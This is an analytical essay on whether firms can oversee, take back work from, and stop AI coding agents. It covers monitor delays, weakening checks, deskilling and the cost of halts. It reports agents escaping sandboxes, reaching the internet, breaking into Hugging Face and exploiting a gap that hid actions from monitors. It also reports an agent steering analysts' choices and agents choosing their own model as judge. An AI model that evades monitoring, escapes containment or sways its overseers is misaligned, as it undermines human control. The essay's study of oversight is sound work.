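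A monitor's delay matters as well as its coverage. OpenAI's monitor covers about 99.9% of internal coding traffic with a delay of about 30 minutes, according to Help Net Security. That is fast enough to check a change that waits a day before release, but not one that an engineer merges after ten minutes. Carlucci and colleagues describe monitoring at both OpenAI and Anthropic as happening after a session ends, so a warning may arrive when the code is already in use. Raj later describes a monitor that checks Anthropic's agents before each action, which suggests that Anthropic no longer relies only on monitoring after the session.

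### How checks can weaken without anything failing

Carlucci and colleagues asked how the checks at a careful AI developer could get worse even if every part worked as intended. They used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, a safety engineering technique in which the analyst treats everyday work as linked activities and examines what happens when several of them are barely acceptable at the same time. They identified four patterns by which the checks could get worse.

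In the first, controls loosen together. Over several months, staff grant exceptions to permissions, delete monitoring rules that never caught anything, and keep the same review rules as the number of changes grows. Each decision is reasonable, but the same pressure for speed lies behind all of them. Suppose a company has three independent checks that each miss 10% of faults. Together they miss 0.1%. If each check slips to missing 30%, together they miss 2.7%, or 27 times as many, but a manager who looks at any one check sees only a threefold increase. Carlucci and colleagues also found that public documents describe several of these controls without identifying who keeps the underlying rules up to date. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so it may be nobody's job to notice the combined effect.

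The second pattern is upgrading the model but keeping the old monitors. An upgrade can change an agent's habits overnight, but staff set the monitors' thresholds by watching the previous model. If the payments firm's old agent retried a command many times when something was wrong, an alarm for repeated commands may miss the problem in a new agent that fails in some other way.

The third is that agent-written code becomes the standard. The agent reads the codebase to learn how the company does things, adds its own code, and reads the combined result before its next task. After a year or two, the agent has written much of what reviewers use to judge whether new code looks normal, including the tests. If the payments firm's agent habitually rounds currency conversions in the wrong direction, the tests it writes will expect the wrong amount.

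In the fourth, the agent's explanation anchors the reviewer. The agent submits its code with an explanation of what the code does and why. A reviewer who reads this first tends to confirm that the code fits it, instead of working out independently what the code does. Carlucci and colleagues think this affects careful reviewers too, so extra time would not solve it.

They derived all four patterns from public documents and observed none of them in a company. The method is meant for studying how people actually work, but they had only descriptions of how the work is supposed to go. They also used a language model to help suggest candidate patterns, some of which they dropped as unrealistic or uninformative. The four patterns are best used as a list of things for a company to look for. Evidence from the company that He and colleagues studied partly supports the first pattern. Comments there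 became rarer as the volume grew, and late in the period the company began to approve some pull requests automatically.

### Analysts who adopted the agent's view

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), an Anthropic trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, offers some experimental support for the fourth pattern, though from a different kind of work. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin recruited 61 analysts with experience of causal inference (working out from data what causes what). Fifty worked with Claude Code, and eleven chose to work without an agent. Each had to recommend whether a fictional farmers' cooperative should expand an advice programme for its members.

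Along the way, the analysts made four choices, each between two defensible options. One choice, described in The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*, was whether to measure productivity by harvest per hectare or per unit of cost. For each choice, a secret coin toss decided which option the agent would argue for. The researchers told the agent not to distort the data and to concede if the evidence went against its option.

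A coin toss decided which option the agent argued for, so if the agent had no influence, the analysts would have chosen its option about half the time. They chose it 86% of the time. That is the rate we would see if the agent decided 72% of the choices and the analysts made the other 28% independently, agreeing with it by chance in half of those. The rate ranged from 81% for which farms to include to 92% for how to measure productivity, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*. Analysts who had already stated a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other option, and in 6% when it agreed with them.

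Afterwards, 77% of the analysts used the agent's arguments in at least one of their explanations, and 15% said where the arguments came from. Just over half thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. The agent had influenced these analysts about as much as it had influenced the others, Obozrevatel reports. If a company asks its reviewers whether they are forming their own judgement, some could therefore sincerely say yes and be wrong.

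The 86% figure doesn't measure how often reviewers accept bad work, because both options were reasonable and an analyst therefore lost little by going along with the agent. The researchers had also made the agents' preferences stronger than normal, and the analysts worked with the agent throughout, whereas a code reviewer usually receives a finished change.

The agent also had much less influence on the analysts' final recommendation, which depended largely on whether the programme's measured benefit cleared a set threshold. When the agent favoured expansion, 54% recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured something else. This gap was 18 percentage points, against 72 points (86% minus 14%) for the four earlier choices. However, those earlier choices could have changed the measured benefit itself.

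Six of the eleven analysts who worked alone made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the fifty who used the agent. Those who worked alone chose to do so and had less experience on average, so the difference doesn't prove that the agent prevented errors, but it gives little reason to refuse the agent's help.

### Losing track of an agent that does nothing wrong

Deferring to an agent is most dangerous if the agent is misaligned, but people can lose track of their own company's work even when the agent is aligned. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind had published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm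 by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months looking for weaknesses in the argument.

One route to harm they describe is a gradual handover much like the payments firm's, which can happen without any scheming. People need to understand the system's state and be able to intervene to stay in control, so their control weakens as their understanding shrinks, "even if the model remains aligned".

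Suppose the payments firm's agent has honestly and competently revised the fraud rules forty times in a year. A new law then forbids firms to use a customer's postcode in fraud decisions. The firm has to tell the regulator whether its rules use postcodes, either directly or through another signal that stands in for them. The agent can answer and may well be right, but if nobody at the firm can check the answer, the firm has to take it on trust when it reports to the regulator.

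Barrett and colleagues consider this kind of drift highly plausible where oversight is weak, because similar things have happened even in safety-conscious industries. They did not measure it at DeepMind. Two of the reviewers, Sean Fillingham and James Walpole, also co-wrote the paper describing the four patterns above, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other.

The evidence is firmer that severe harm can occur without anyone hiding anything. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows systems. The harm was severe because the update had access to so many machines and the ordinary checks failed.

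### AI reviewers, tests and proofs

The natural reply is Narayanan and Kapoor's point that people can control a system without understanding everything it does. AI can also supply more of the tests and audits needed for that control. An AI reviewer can read all 600 changes a day without getting tired. With a good test suite, an engineer who understands what the tests require can check a huge number of cases, as the port of Bun showed.

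A machine-checked proof can go further. An engineer writes a precise statement, such as that total refunds on a payment can never exceed the original amount. An AI system then writes a proof that the code satisfies the statement, and a small, well-understood program verifies every step. The engineer has to understand the statement and trust the checking program, but doesn't have to read the proof, however long it is.

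If 500 of the 600 daily changes are fully covered by tests and proofs that people understand, the ten reviewers can read 80 of the remaining 100. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI review spread to 84% of pull requests while the share of reverts stayed flat. This is weak evidence that the AI reviewers caught much of what people no longer looked for, since the flat rate has other possible explanations. He and colleagues also note that research on how well automated reviewers work has barely begun.

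The main limit of AI review is that the reviewer may share the author's blind spots. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 10% of ordinary faults at random, but 5% of all faults are of a kind the underlying model doesn't recognise. One reviewer then misses 14.5% of all faults (the 5% plus a tenth of the other 95%). Three copies of the reviewer miss about 5.1%, and thirty copies still miss 5%. A person or another company's model could catch some of those remaining faults if their blind spots are different. Barrett and colleagues make a similar objection to treating AI systems like human employees, whose mistakes are less likely to coincide.

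A company may end up with this problem without choosing it. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* describes an experiment in which coding agents told to design an evaluation system tended to pick their own model as the judge. If the payments firm asks its agent to set up a review process, someone should check which model does the reviewing.

Tests and proofs have a related weakness, because they cover only what somebody thought to check. A proof that refunds never exceed payments won't reveal that the agent rejects valid claims written in poor English. To think of checking for that, someone at the firm has to read some of the claims and be able to recognize a fair decision.

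## Skills and staff needed to take the work back

People learn to recognise a fair refund decision by making refund decisions, and the payments firm's clerks now make far fewer of them. Its engineers likewise learn by handling releases, and they now handle far fewer. If the firm ever stops using the agent, it may have too few people who can do the work, even if it never dismissed anyone.

### Bainbridge's irony

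*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) considers industrial plants where a machine runs the process and a human operator takes over when something abnormal happens. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate, which leaves the operator with the remaining cases, and these tend to be rare and hard. Operators used to prepare for such cases by running the plant every day. After automation, they no longer get that practice but are still responsible for handling those cases.

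Suppose eight engineers at the payments firm share the incident rota, and the firm has 30 incidents a month. In month 0, each engineer handles about 45 incidents a year. By month 24, the agent resolves 28 of the 30 and phones a person about the two it could not resolve, so each engineer handles only three a year.

This can go unnoticed for years. The first operators of an automated plant had often run it by hand, and Bainbridge pointed out that the plant depends on skills their successors will have had no chance to learn. A firm whose staff handle every emergency well in the first two years might wrongly conclude that its staff always will. She also argued that the most reliable automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

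A company can lose the ability to do the work because its skilled people get worse, leave, or are replaced by people who never learn it. Suppose all 20 people in the operations team can work by hand in month 0. Each year 15% of them leave, and those who stay lose 10% of their speed for lack of practice. Their replacements learn only to supervise the agent. After five years, the team can do as much manual work as about 5.2 of the original people could in month 0 (20 × 0.85⁵ × 0.9⁵).

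| What the firm does | Manual capacity after five years |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.2 people |
| Keeps those who stay in practice | 8.9 people |
| Persuades everyone to stay, without practice | 11.8 people |
| Keeps people in practice and teaches every replacement to work by hand | 20 people |

The rates are invented, but practice drills alone would fall short at most plausible rates because they do not replace people who have left.

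### Do experts get worse?

The most direct evidence on fading skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Software can mark suspected polyps on the screen during the examination. A 2025 Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues measured how well doctors did without the software once they were used to having it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres performed 795 colonoscopies without AI in the three months before the software arrived and 648 without it in the three months after. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

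If the software caused the whole fall, doctors working without it would find adenomas in about 60 fewer patients in every thousand. But nobody assigned patients at random, and the two groups may have differed in ways the analysis didn't capture. Something else could also have changed between one three-month period and the next.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

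| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than before. Individually, six of the 13 got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same, which is roughly what chance would produce.

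The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients during the same months, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using the software. Their result is an average over a period without AI, so it could hide a dip in the first few weeks, when a company that had just stopped its agent would be most exposed. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The trial was also too small to rule out a substantial loss. For the experienced group, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

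Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady after the software arrived, though the experience doctors gained over that time could have masked a loss of skill. The colonoscopy studies give reason to check for fading skill but don't establish that it is common.

Research on airline pilots suggests that some parts of a skill last better than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand mostly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed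 instrument. The study was small and did not test the same pilots before they began using automation. If the pattern holds at the payments firm, an engineer may still type the release commands correctly after two years but be slow to notice that the release is going wrong.

The people in these studies all kept doing most of their job. A doctor whose software marks polyps still steers the camera and decides what to remove. An engineer who hands releases to an agent may not make one herself for two years, so the studies could easily understate how much she forgets.

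### Newcomers who never learn

Staff who never learned to do the work have no skills to refresh. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, who also worked on the trial with the 61 analysts, tested how AI affects learning by giving 52 software developers a task with an unfamiliar programming library and randomly choosing who could use AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that the AI users scored 17% lower on a later test without AI and did not finish the task significantly faster. The effect was 0.74 standard deviations, so if scores follow a bell curve, about 77% of the developers who learned without AI did better than the average AI user. Those who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest.

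This experiment is stronger evidence of causation than the Polish study because it used random assignment, but it covers only one learning task and a small group. A junior engineer who works with an agent for a year might catch up or fall further behind.

Evidence from a real loss of access is more reassuring, but limited. When Italy blocked ChatGPT in spring 2023, Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the work of 36,000 GitHub users. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), less experienced programmers worked faster and wrote better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became slightly slower at routine tasks. ChatGPT had been public for only about four months, so hardly anyone had had time to forget how to program. It was also a chatbot that offered suggestions, and no company had built its releases around it.

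Newcomers also can't learn a job if nobody hires them to do it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) is based on the company's employment records, AI usage and hiring decisions, and on interviews with 17 employees. Juniors' share of technical staff fell from 21% to 14% after early 2025, and their share of technical hires from 27% to 9%, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*.

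Anthropic probably has at least 1.8 times as many junior technical employees as it had in early 2025, even though their share of technical staff fell by a third. Its workforce tripled in a year while the technical share fell from 61% to 56%, so technical staff grew about 2.75-fold. Each junior also has more senior colleagues to learn from, about six instead of four.

It is also unclear how much of the change is due to AI. In an April survey reported by NDTV, only about one in three managers in machine learning and one in five in software engineering said AI had led them to hire fewer people. A well-known company that can attract experienced people might prefer them anyway when it has to grow this fast. Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* notes that the study does not by itself show that AI caused the shift and that Anthropic is not representative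 of other employers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), researchers quoted by the Guardian also questioned the report's motives and framing. The newspaper separately notes that Anthropic could list on the stock market as early as November.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark does think AI is the reason. In an interview quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, he said the company was hiring more very experienced people because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". Those people probably built much of their intuition by doing the work that Claude now does, which is Bainbridge's point about the first generation of operators. The policy is sensible for one company, but if every company hires this way, none will train the next generation.

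National figures for the United States show a similar pattern but don't establish its cause. Fortune (2025) reported a Stanford study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among early-career workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. An August 2026 update by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in such jobs 19% below that of their peers. Remote work is another possible explanation. The jobs most exposed to AI are largely done at a screen, so people can often do them from home, where beginners are harder to train. Companies might therefore hire fewer beginners even without AI.

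Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory sees no significant effect of AI on the US labour market so far. According to Fortune (2026), he found that unemployment had not risen more among workers in exposed jobs than among others. That doesn't contradict the Stanford result, because unemployment statistics classify people by their last job, so graduates who have never had one aren't counted under any occupation. Mint's *AI automation reshapes recruitment as Anthropic sees entry-level hiring drop to 9%* quotes a similar point from the Anthropic report, that protecting current employees "will not benefit those not hired to begin with". For a company that may want its work back in 2032, the number of people with several years' experience by then matters more than why entry-level hiring fell.

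### What nobody wrote down

When experienced people leave, they also take knowledge of how the work used to be done. The payments firm's old release procedure might tell the engineer to wait ten minutes after the first server restarts. The engineer who wrote it knew to wait forty minutes on the last day of the month, when the bank's system was slow, but she left this out because everyone on the team knew it. If the agent has learned from two years of logs to allow for the delay, the firm may not discover the omission until its first manual release at the end of a month.

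The United States lost the knowledge needed to make a nuclear weapons material, code-named Fogbank, in much this way. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office reported that the responsible agency had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s, and that almost all the staff with the expertise had retired or left. Engineers trying to make it again eventually found that the old process had depended on an impurity whose importance the original workers had not known. Exit interviews could not have recorded this detail, but regular production would have preserved it.

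Fast growth has a similar effect to staff turnover. Because Anthropic tripled in size within a year, at least two thirds of its employees joined after Claude Code came out in February 2025 and have never seen how the company worked without it. They may also be less likely to ask longer-serving colleagues about it. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and interviewed 53 people. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that some said they now asked Claude questions they would once have asked a colleague, which left fewer opportunities for mentoring.

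### What Klarna reversed

The Swedish payments company Klarna is the best-known example of a company that brought people back. In February 2024, it announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer service chats in its first month, two thirds of the total. According to Fortune (2025), chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski admitted in May 2025 that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and ended up with "lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person.

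The reversal was smaller than this suggests. The chatbot still handled two thirds of inquiries, according to CX Dive. The new hiring was a pilot with a group of people who could log in and work remotely, and Klarna hoped they would eventually replace the few thousand agents it outsourced to other firms, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. A spokesperson told Fortune that Klarna would still not replace employees who left, except by hiring freelance customer-service agents. Siemiatkowski later said that the change did not necessarily mean large-scale rehiring, according to ITPro. Klarna changed who did the human part of the work and made human agents easier to reach, but it does not appear to have taken much work back from the AI.

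Klarna's case still counts as evidence against strong claims of lock-in. The company noticed a decline in quality, said so in public and started hiring within about 15 months of its announcement. But it had advantages that other companies may lack. Many people can already answer a customer's question about a late payment, and a new hire needs to learn only Klarna's products and rules. Thousands of outsourced agents had also kept using the human process every day. The payments firm is in a similar position with refunds if its clerks still decide the larger ones. For releases, it would need people who know its own software, and the only ones it could hire are its former employees.

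### When losing a skill does no harm

Companies often lose skills without regretting it. Very few programmers can write machine code, the numerical instructions that a processor executes, because programs called compilers produce it for them. This does no harm, since compilers are predictable, there are several to choose from, and a few specialists still understand what they do. Keeping a company's whole staff in practice at writing machine code would waste their time.

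A company can also safely lose a skill that it may need again, as long as people can relearn it before the interruption does serious damage. The payments firm can let its clerks lose the skill of judging refunds if new clerks can learn it in three days and customers will tolerate a ten-day delay. It can't let its engineers forget how to do manual releases if they would need six weeks to relearn and a security flaw has to be fixed within two days. Preparing the annual report for the regulator may take two months to relearn, but that delay is harmless if the agent fails in January and the report is due in December.

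Relearning might realistically take six weeks while five people who used to make releases are still there to teach the others, but once they have all left, the team may need six months. The amount of work matters too. An engineer who could make ten releases a week in month 0 cannot make sixty in month 24, however well she remembers how. The firm could get by for a while by making only the urgent ones, which would also give its engineers practice. Wilmers and colleagues report, for example, that by August 2026 Anthropic's interactive agents were running for six times as many hours as its employees worked, and Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* gives a ratio of 19 to one in the research organisations. Running time doesn't measure output, so the employees wouldn't necessarily need to work 19 times as long to replace the agents, but they would probably have to drop many projects.

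A skill may also be worth keeping because people need it to check the agent, even if nobody will ever do the work by hand again. Some of the engineers Anthropic surveyed worried about losing the deeper skills needed to write and criticise code. The payments firm's engineers can forget the commands for a manual release, since they can look them up, but they still need to be able to tell from the first ten minutes of payments that a release is charging customers twice.

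## Stopping the system in time and at a bearable cost

An engineer who can tell within ten minutes that a release is charging customers twice still has to stop it. To stop an AI agent, a company needs a stop command that works, that is given in time, and whose consequences the company can bear. People who ask whether a company can switch its agent off are usually thinking only of the first condition. Who may give the order is a separate matter of company rules and law.

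### Whether the command works

By month 24, several copies of the payments firm's agent run at once, and they have scheduled overnight refund jobs and started scripts on other servers. If an engineer kills the copy that is misbehaving, the others keep running and the 2 a.m. refunds still go out. Some servers also restart any program that stops unexpectedly, which is normally helpful but would bring the agent back. The firm can find gaps like these by halting the agent on a quiet Sunday and checking whether any money still moves.

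AI developers have a harder version of this problem, because a capable agent may leave the environment that the stop command covers. In autumn 2026 OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that these teams found weaknesses that let agents escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses and found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

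METR and another AI safety organisation, Redwood Research, had also reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Such an exploit could prevent a timely halt, because people can't stop activity they don't know about. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

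### Whether it comes in time

Carlucci and colleagues studied late stop commands with a second safety engineering technique, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis. The analyst draws a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back, then works out how each command could lead to harm. They applied it to a generic AI developer whose safety staff can kill a running copy of the coding agent. One hazard they list is that the staff give this command only after the agent has produced something dangerous.

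Two problems could keep a company from stopping an agent in time. With procedural delay, somebody correctly sees that the agent has to stop, but the company takes too long to decide. With missing or delayed feedback, a warning exists but sits in a queue or gets lost before it reaches the person who could act. In both cases, every component may be working as designed, so testing the stop button alone would not reveal the problem.

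Pistillo and colleagues quote OpenAI's published response times for an incident in September 2026. OpenAI's monitor flagged the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended 2.5 hours after that. Slow feedback therefore explains only about a tenth of the total response time of up to 2 hours and 48 minutes, since a person was involved after the first 18 minutes. These three figures alone don't separate the time spent understanding the problem, getting a decision and carrying it out.

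If the payments firm responded at the same speed to a release that double-charges 200 customers a minute, events would go like this:

| Minutes after the fault begins | What happens | Double charges so far |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | The monitor flags the release | 3,000 |
| 18 | An engineer starts to review the flag | 3,600 |
| 25 | The firm reaches the most it can correct before shops start to leave | 5,000 |
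| 168 | The firm stops the release | 33,600 |

The engineer has seven minutes to understand the problem and stop it.

Many flags at once would slow the response further. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that an incident with 5,000 flags would take almost two years to clear at 50 transcripts a week, the rate at which people at Anthropic review them. They accept that a company could probably speed up its reviews in an emergency, but doubt this would be enough in a severe one.

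An obvious remedy is to have software stop the system. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI wrote that it needed safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". Some monitors already block individual actions within seconds, but Pistillo and colleagues point out that the agent can then keep looking for another way to do the same thing. OpenAI also says that when a model runs for hours or days, checking one action at a time no longer reveals what the whole sequence is meant to achieve.

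A company that lets an AI monitor end whole runs can stop them faster, but it also hands one more decision to an AI. It could instead use a plain rule, such as stopping all payouts when refunds in any hour exceed three times the usual amount. Anyone at the firm can understand that rule, and it would catch a burst of wrong refunds, but not an agent that slowly refuses more and more valid claims.

Knight Capital, a US stock-trading firm, had no automatic limit of this kind on 1 August 2012, when it lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reconstructed the events in an October 2013 order. A technician had copied new order-routing software to only seven of eight servers. On the eighth server, a setting meant for the new software activated an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. This function kept sending orders because it could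 no longer tell when a customer's order was complete. It produced about four million trades from 212 customer orders.

About an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems began sending staff emails that mentioned the error. They sent 97, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts and staff did not generally read them. Staff also had no written procedure for such an incident, and the tool that tracked the firm's positions relied entirely on people watching it. Engineers looked for the cause while the system kept trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function there as well.

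Both of the delays that Carlucci and colleagues describe occurred at Knight, and one attempted fix made things worse. Knight lost an average of $10 million a minute, so stopping ten minutes earlier would have saved around $100 million. The case also supports the view that AI agents pose an ordinary problem. Knight's software was a fixed program that its engineers could read line by line, and the remedies, such as automatic loss limits and a rehearsed procedure, were ordinary too.

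### When a stop is worth its cost

At the moment of an alarm, a firm seldom knows whether the fault is real. Let p be the chance that it is real and serious, L the loss if the agent keeps running with it, and C the cost of stopping, including lost sales, overtime and late releases. If the firm lets the agent run, it expects to lose p·L. If it stops the agent, it pays C whether or not there was a fault. It should therefore stop when

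p·L > C, which is the same as p > C/L

Suppose a serious fault would cost the payments firm $20 million. In month 6 a halt costs only $0.2 million, because engineers still carry out releases and clerks still decide most refunds. The firm should therefore stop the agent whenever the chance of a serious fault is above 1%. By month 24 a halt costs $4 million, so stopping the agent is worthwhile only if that chance is above 20%.

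Suppose the monitor raises an alarm that has a 10% chance of being right, and the expected loss from ignoring it is $2 million. In month 6 the firm would pay $0.2 million to stop the agent, but in month 24 it lets the agent run, only because stopping has become more expensive. The alarm is just as reliable as before and the managers are just as careful.

This assumes that stopping prevents the whole loss. If a late stop prevents only a fraction f of it, the firm should stop when p·f·L > C. If half the damage is already done, the two thresholds double to 2% and 40%. Once stopping would prevent less than $4 million of the loss, the month-24 firm shouldn't stop even if it is certain the fault is real.

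A good objection to the example is that the possible loss usually grows as the agent does more. If the month-6 agent could have done only $1 million of damage, the threshold was already 20% then, and the firm has become no slower to react. The threshold rises only if the cost of stopping grows faster than the possible loss. This is most likely when the firm can no longer stop one function without stopping others. A refund fault may be no worse than it was a year ago, but if halting refunds now also halts releases and incident response, the firm has to pay for all three interruptions.

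The firm may also have a cheaper choice than a full stop. Carlucci and colleagues derive a requirement that a company whose agent has outgrown its safeguards should either improve the safeguards or restrict the agent to what they can cover. The payments firm could cut the refund limit from $2,000 to $50 and leave everything else running. This might prevent most of a refund loss for a small part of the $4 million.

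So far L has included only the firm's own losses. Suppose the same fault would also cost shoppers and shops $60 million that the firm never has to reimburse. Counting everyone's losses, a 5% chance of the fault would be enough to justify the $4 million stop, but a firm counting only its own would wait until the chance reached 20%.

### Paying to keep the option

The firm can make stopping cheaper by keeping fallback capacity, meaning the people, knowledge and tools to do the work without the agent. Suppose this costs $1 million a year and cuts the cost of a halt from $4 million to $0.5 million. The firm gets one alarm a year, which has a 10% chance of being right, and ignoring a correct alarm loses $20 million. Without the fallback, the firm lets the agent run, because the expected loss of $2 million is less than the $4 million cost of a halt. With the fallback, stopping is worthwhile if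 the alarm has more than a 2.5% chance of being right, so the firm stops the agent and pays $0.5 million. The fallback saves $1.5 million a year on average, more than the $1 million it costs.

The margin is not large, and the calculation again assumes that stopping the system prevents the whole loss. The fallback costs more than it saves if stopping prevents less than three quarters of the loss, or if alarms come less than once every 18 months.

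The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why such an option has value in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered whether to develop a natural area when development can't be undone and people will later know more about its benefits and costs. Preserving the area lets people act on what they learn, so it is worth more than a comparison of average outcomes suggests, even to someone who doesn't mind risk. The payments firm's manual-release team is somewhat similar, because the firm can disband it in a day but might need years to rebuild it. The saving from keeping the team appears only when a manager accounts for future alarms and the firm's ability to respond to them. If she plans as though she will learn nothing new, she sees only $1 million a year spent on people who mostly aren't needed.

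The same reasoning can also favour delaying a stop. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck argue in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) that a firm gives up the option to wait for more information when it takes a step that is costly to reverse. They use this to explain why firms keep a loss-making operation open when closing and reopening it would both be expensive.

Suppose the $20 million loss builds up evenly over ten hours, and one hour of investigation tells the payments firm for certain whether the fault is real. Without a fallback, the firm then has to stop in only one case out of ten. In that case it has already lost $2 million and pays another $4 million for the halt, so the expected cost per alarm is $0.6 million. That is nearly as good as stopping at once with the fallback, and it saves the $1 million upkeep. If the investigation takes five hours, the expected cost rises to $1.4 million,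 and after eight hours a halt costs at least as much as the loss it would prevent. Fast diagnosis can therefore replace much of the fallback, but only while people at the firm can still work out quickly what the agent has done.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped important work in 2026, which is the best evidence that large halts are still possible. In July OpenAI disclosed that it had withdrawn an internal model designed to work alone for long periods, after the model behaved in unwanted ways that the company's tests had not caught. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in thezvi's *openai shares some alignment problems*, the company paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under monitoring. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*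 quotes an OpenAI employee who said that taking down this "well loved system" reduced the company's own acceleration.

Larger pauses followed:

| Start | What stopped | How long | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | OpenAI's training of GPT-6 Astra | Two weeks | Resumed |
| Summer | OpenAI's larger training run for a later model | Until 28 August | Resumed |
| 20 September | OpenAI's training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Resumed on 1 October |
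| November | Anthropic's pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks | Still delayed, until January or later |

On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the summer pauses. The same day, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked the growing risks to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework. thezvi quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling Heath that the company had also moved a lot of computing power to alignment research and new monitoring systems. OpenAI gave the restart date of the larger run in its September post *Path to Astra*.

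The September pause, which followed the incident with the 2.5-hour response, came closest to testing whether OpenAI could do without its agents, because the company stopped both training its most capable models and using them internally. OpenAI later said that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

The median researcher in OpenAI's survey valued frontier coding agents at 40% of the team's headcount. If that estimate is right, losing the agents for 11 days would be like sending 40% of the researchers home for 11 days. That would be expensive, but a rich company could afford it. The actual loss was probably smaller because the pause covered only the most capable models.

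Anthropic's delay is longer but interrupts less. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei called it proactive and said that no security incident had prompted it. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continue, that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and that it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. The delay affects a model that doesn't exist yet, so Anthropic's staff can keep using their present agents. OpenAI's decision to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra likewise took away nothing that people already relied on.

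Most of these halts therefore delayed the companies' future progress but left their daily operations running. A halt at the payments firm would stop the work that moves its customers' money today. An AI developer could be in the same position if agents did most of its useful work. If they did nine tenths of it, halting them all for 11 days would be like sending 90% of the researchers home, and some of those who remained might never have done the work without an agent.

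Agents also helped to end the September pause. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says that before resuming training, the company used its strongest models to test the new containment and fixed flaws they found. That was sensible, since people might have missed those flaws or taken much longer to find them. But a company that needs its agents to check whether restarting is safe cannot switch them all off, and has to trust some while it investigates the others.

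### If the agent is misaligned

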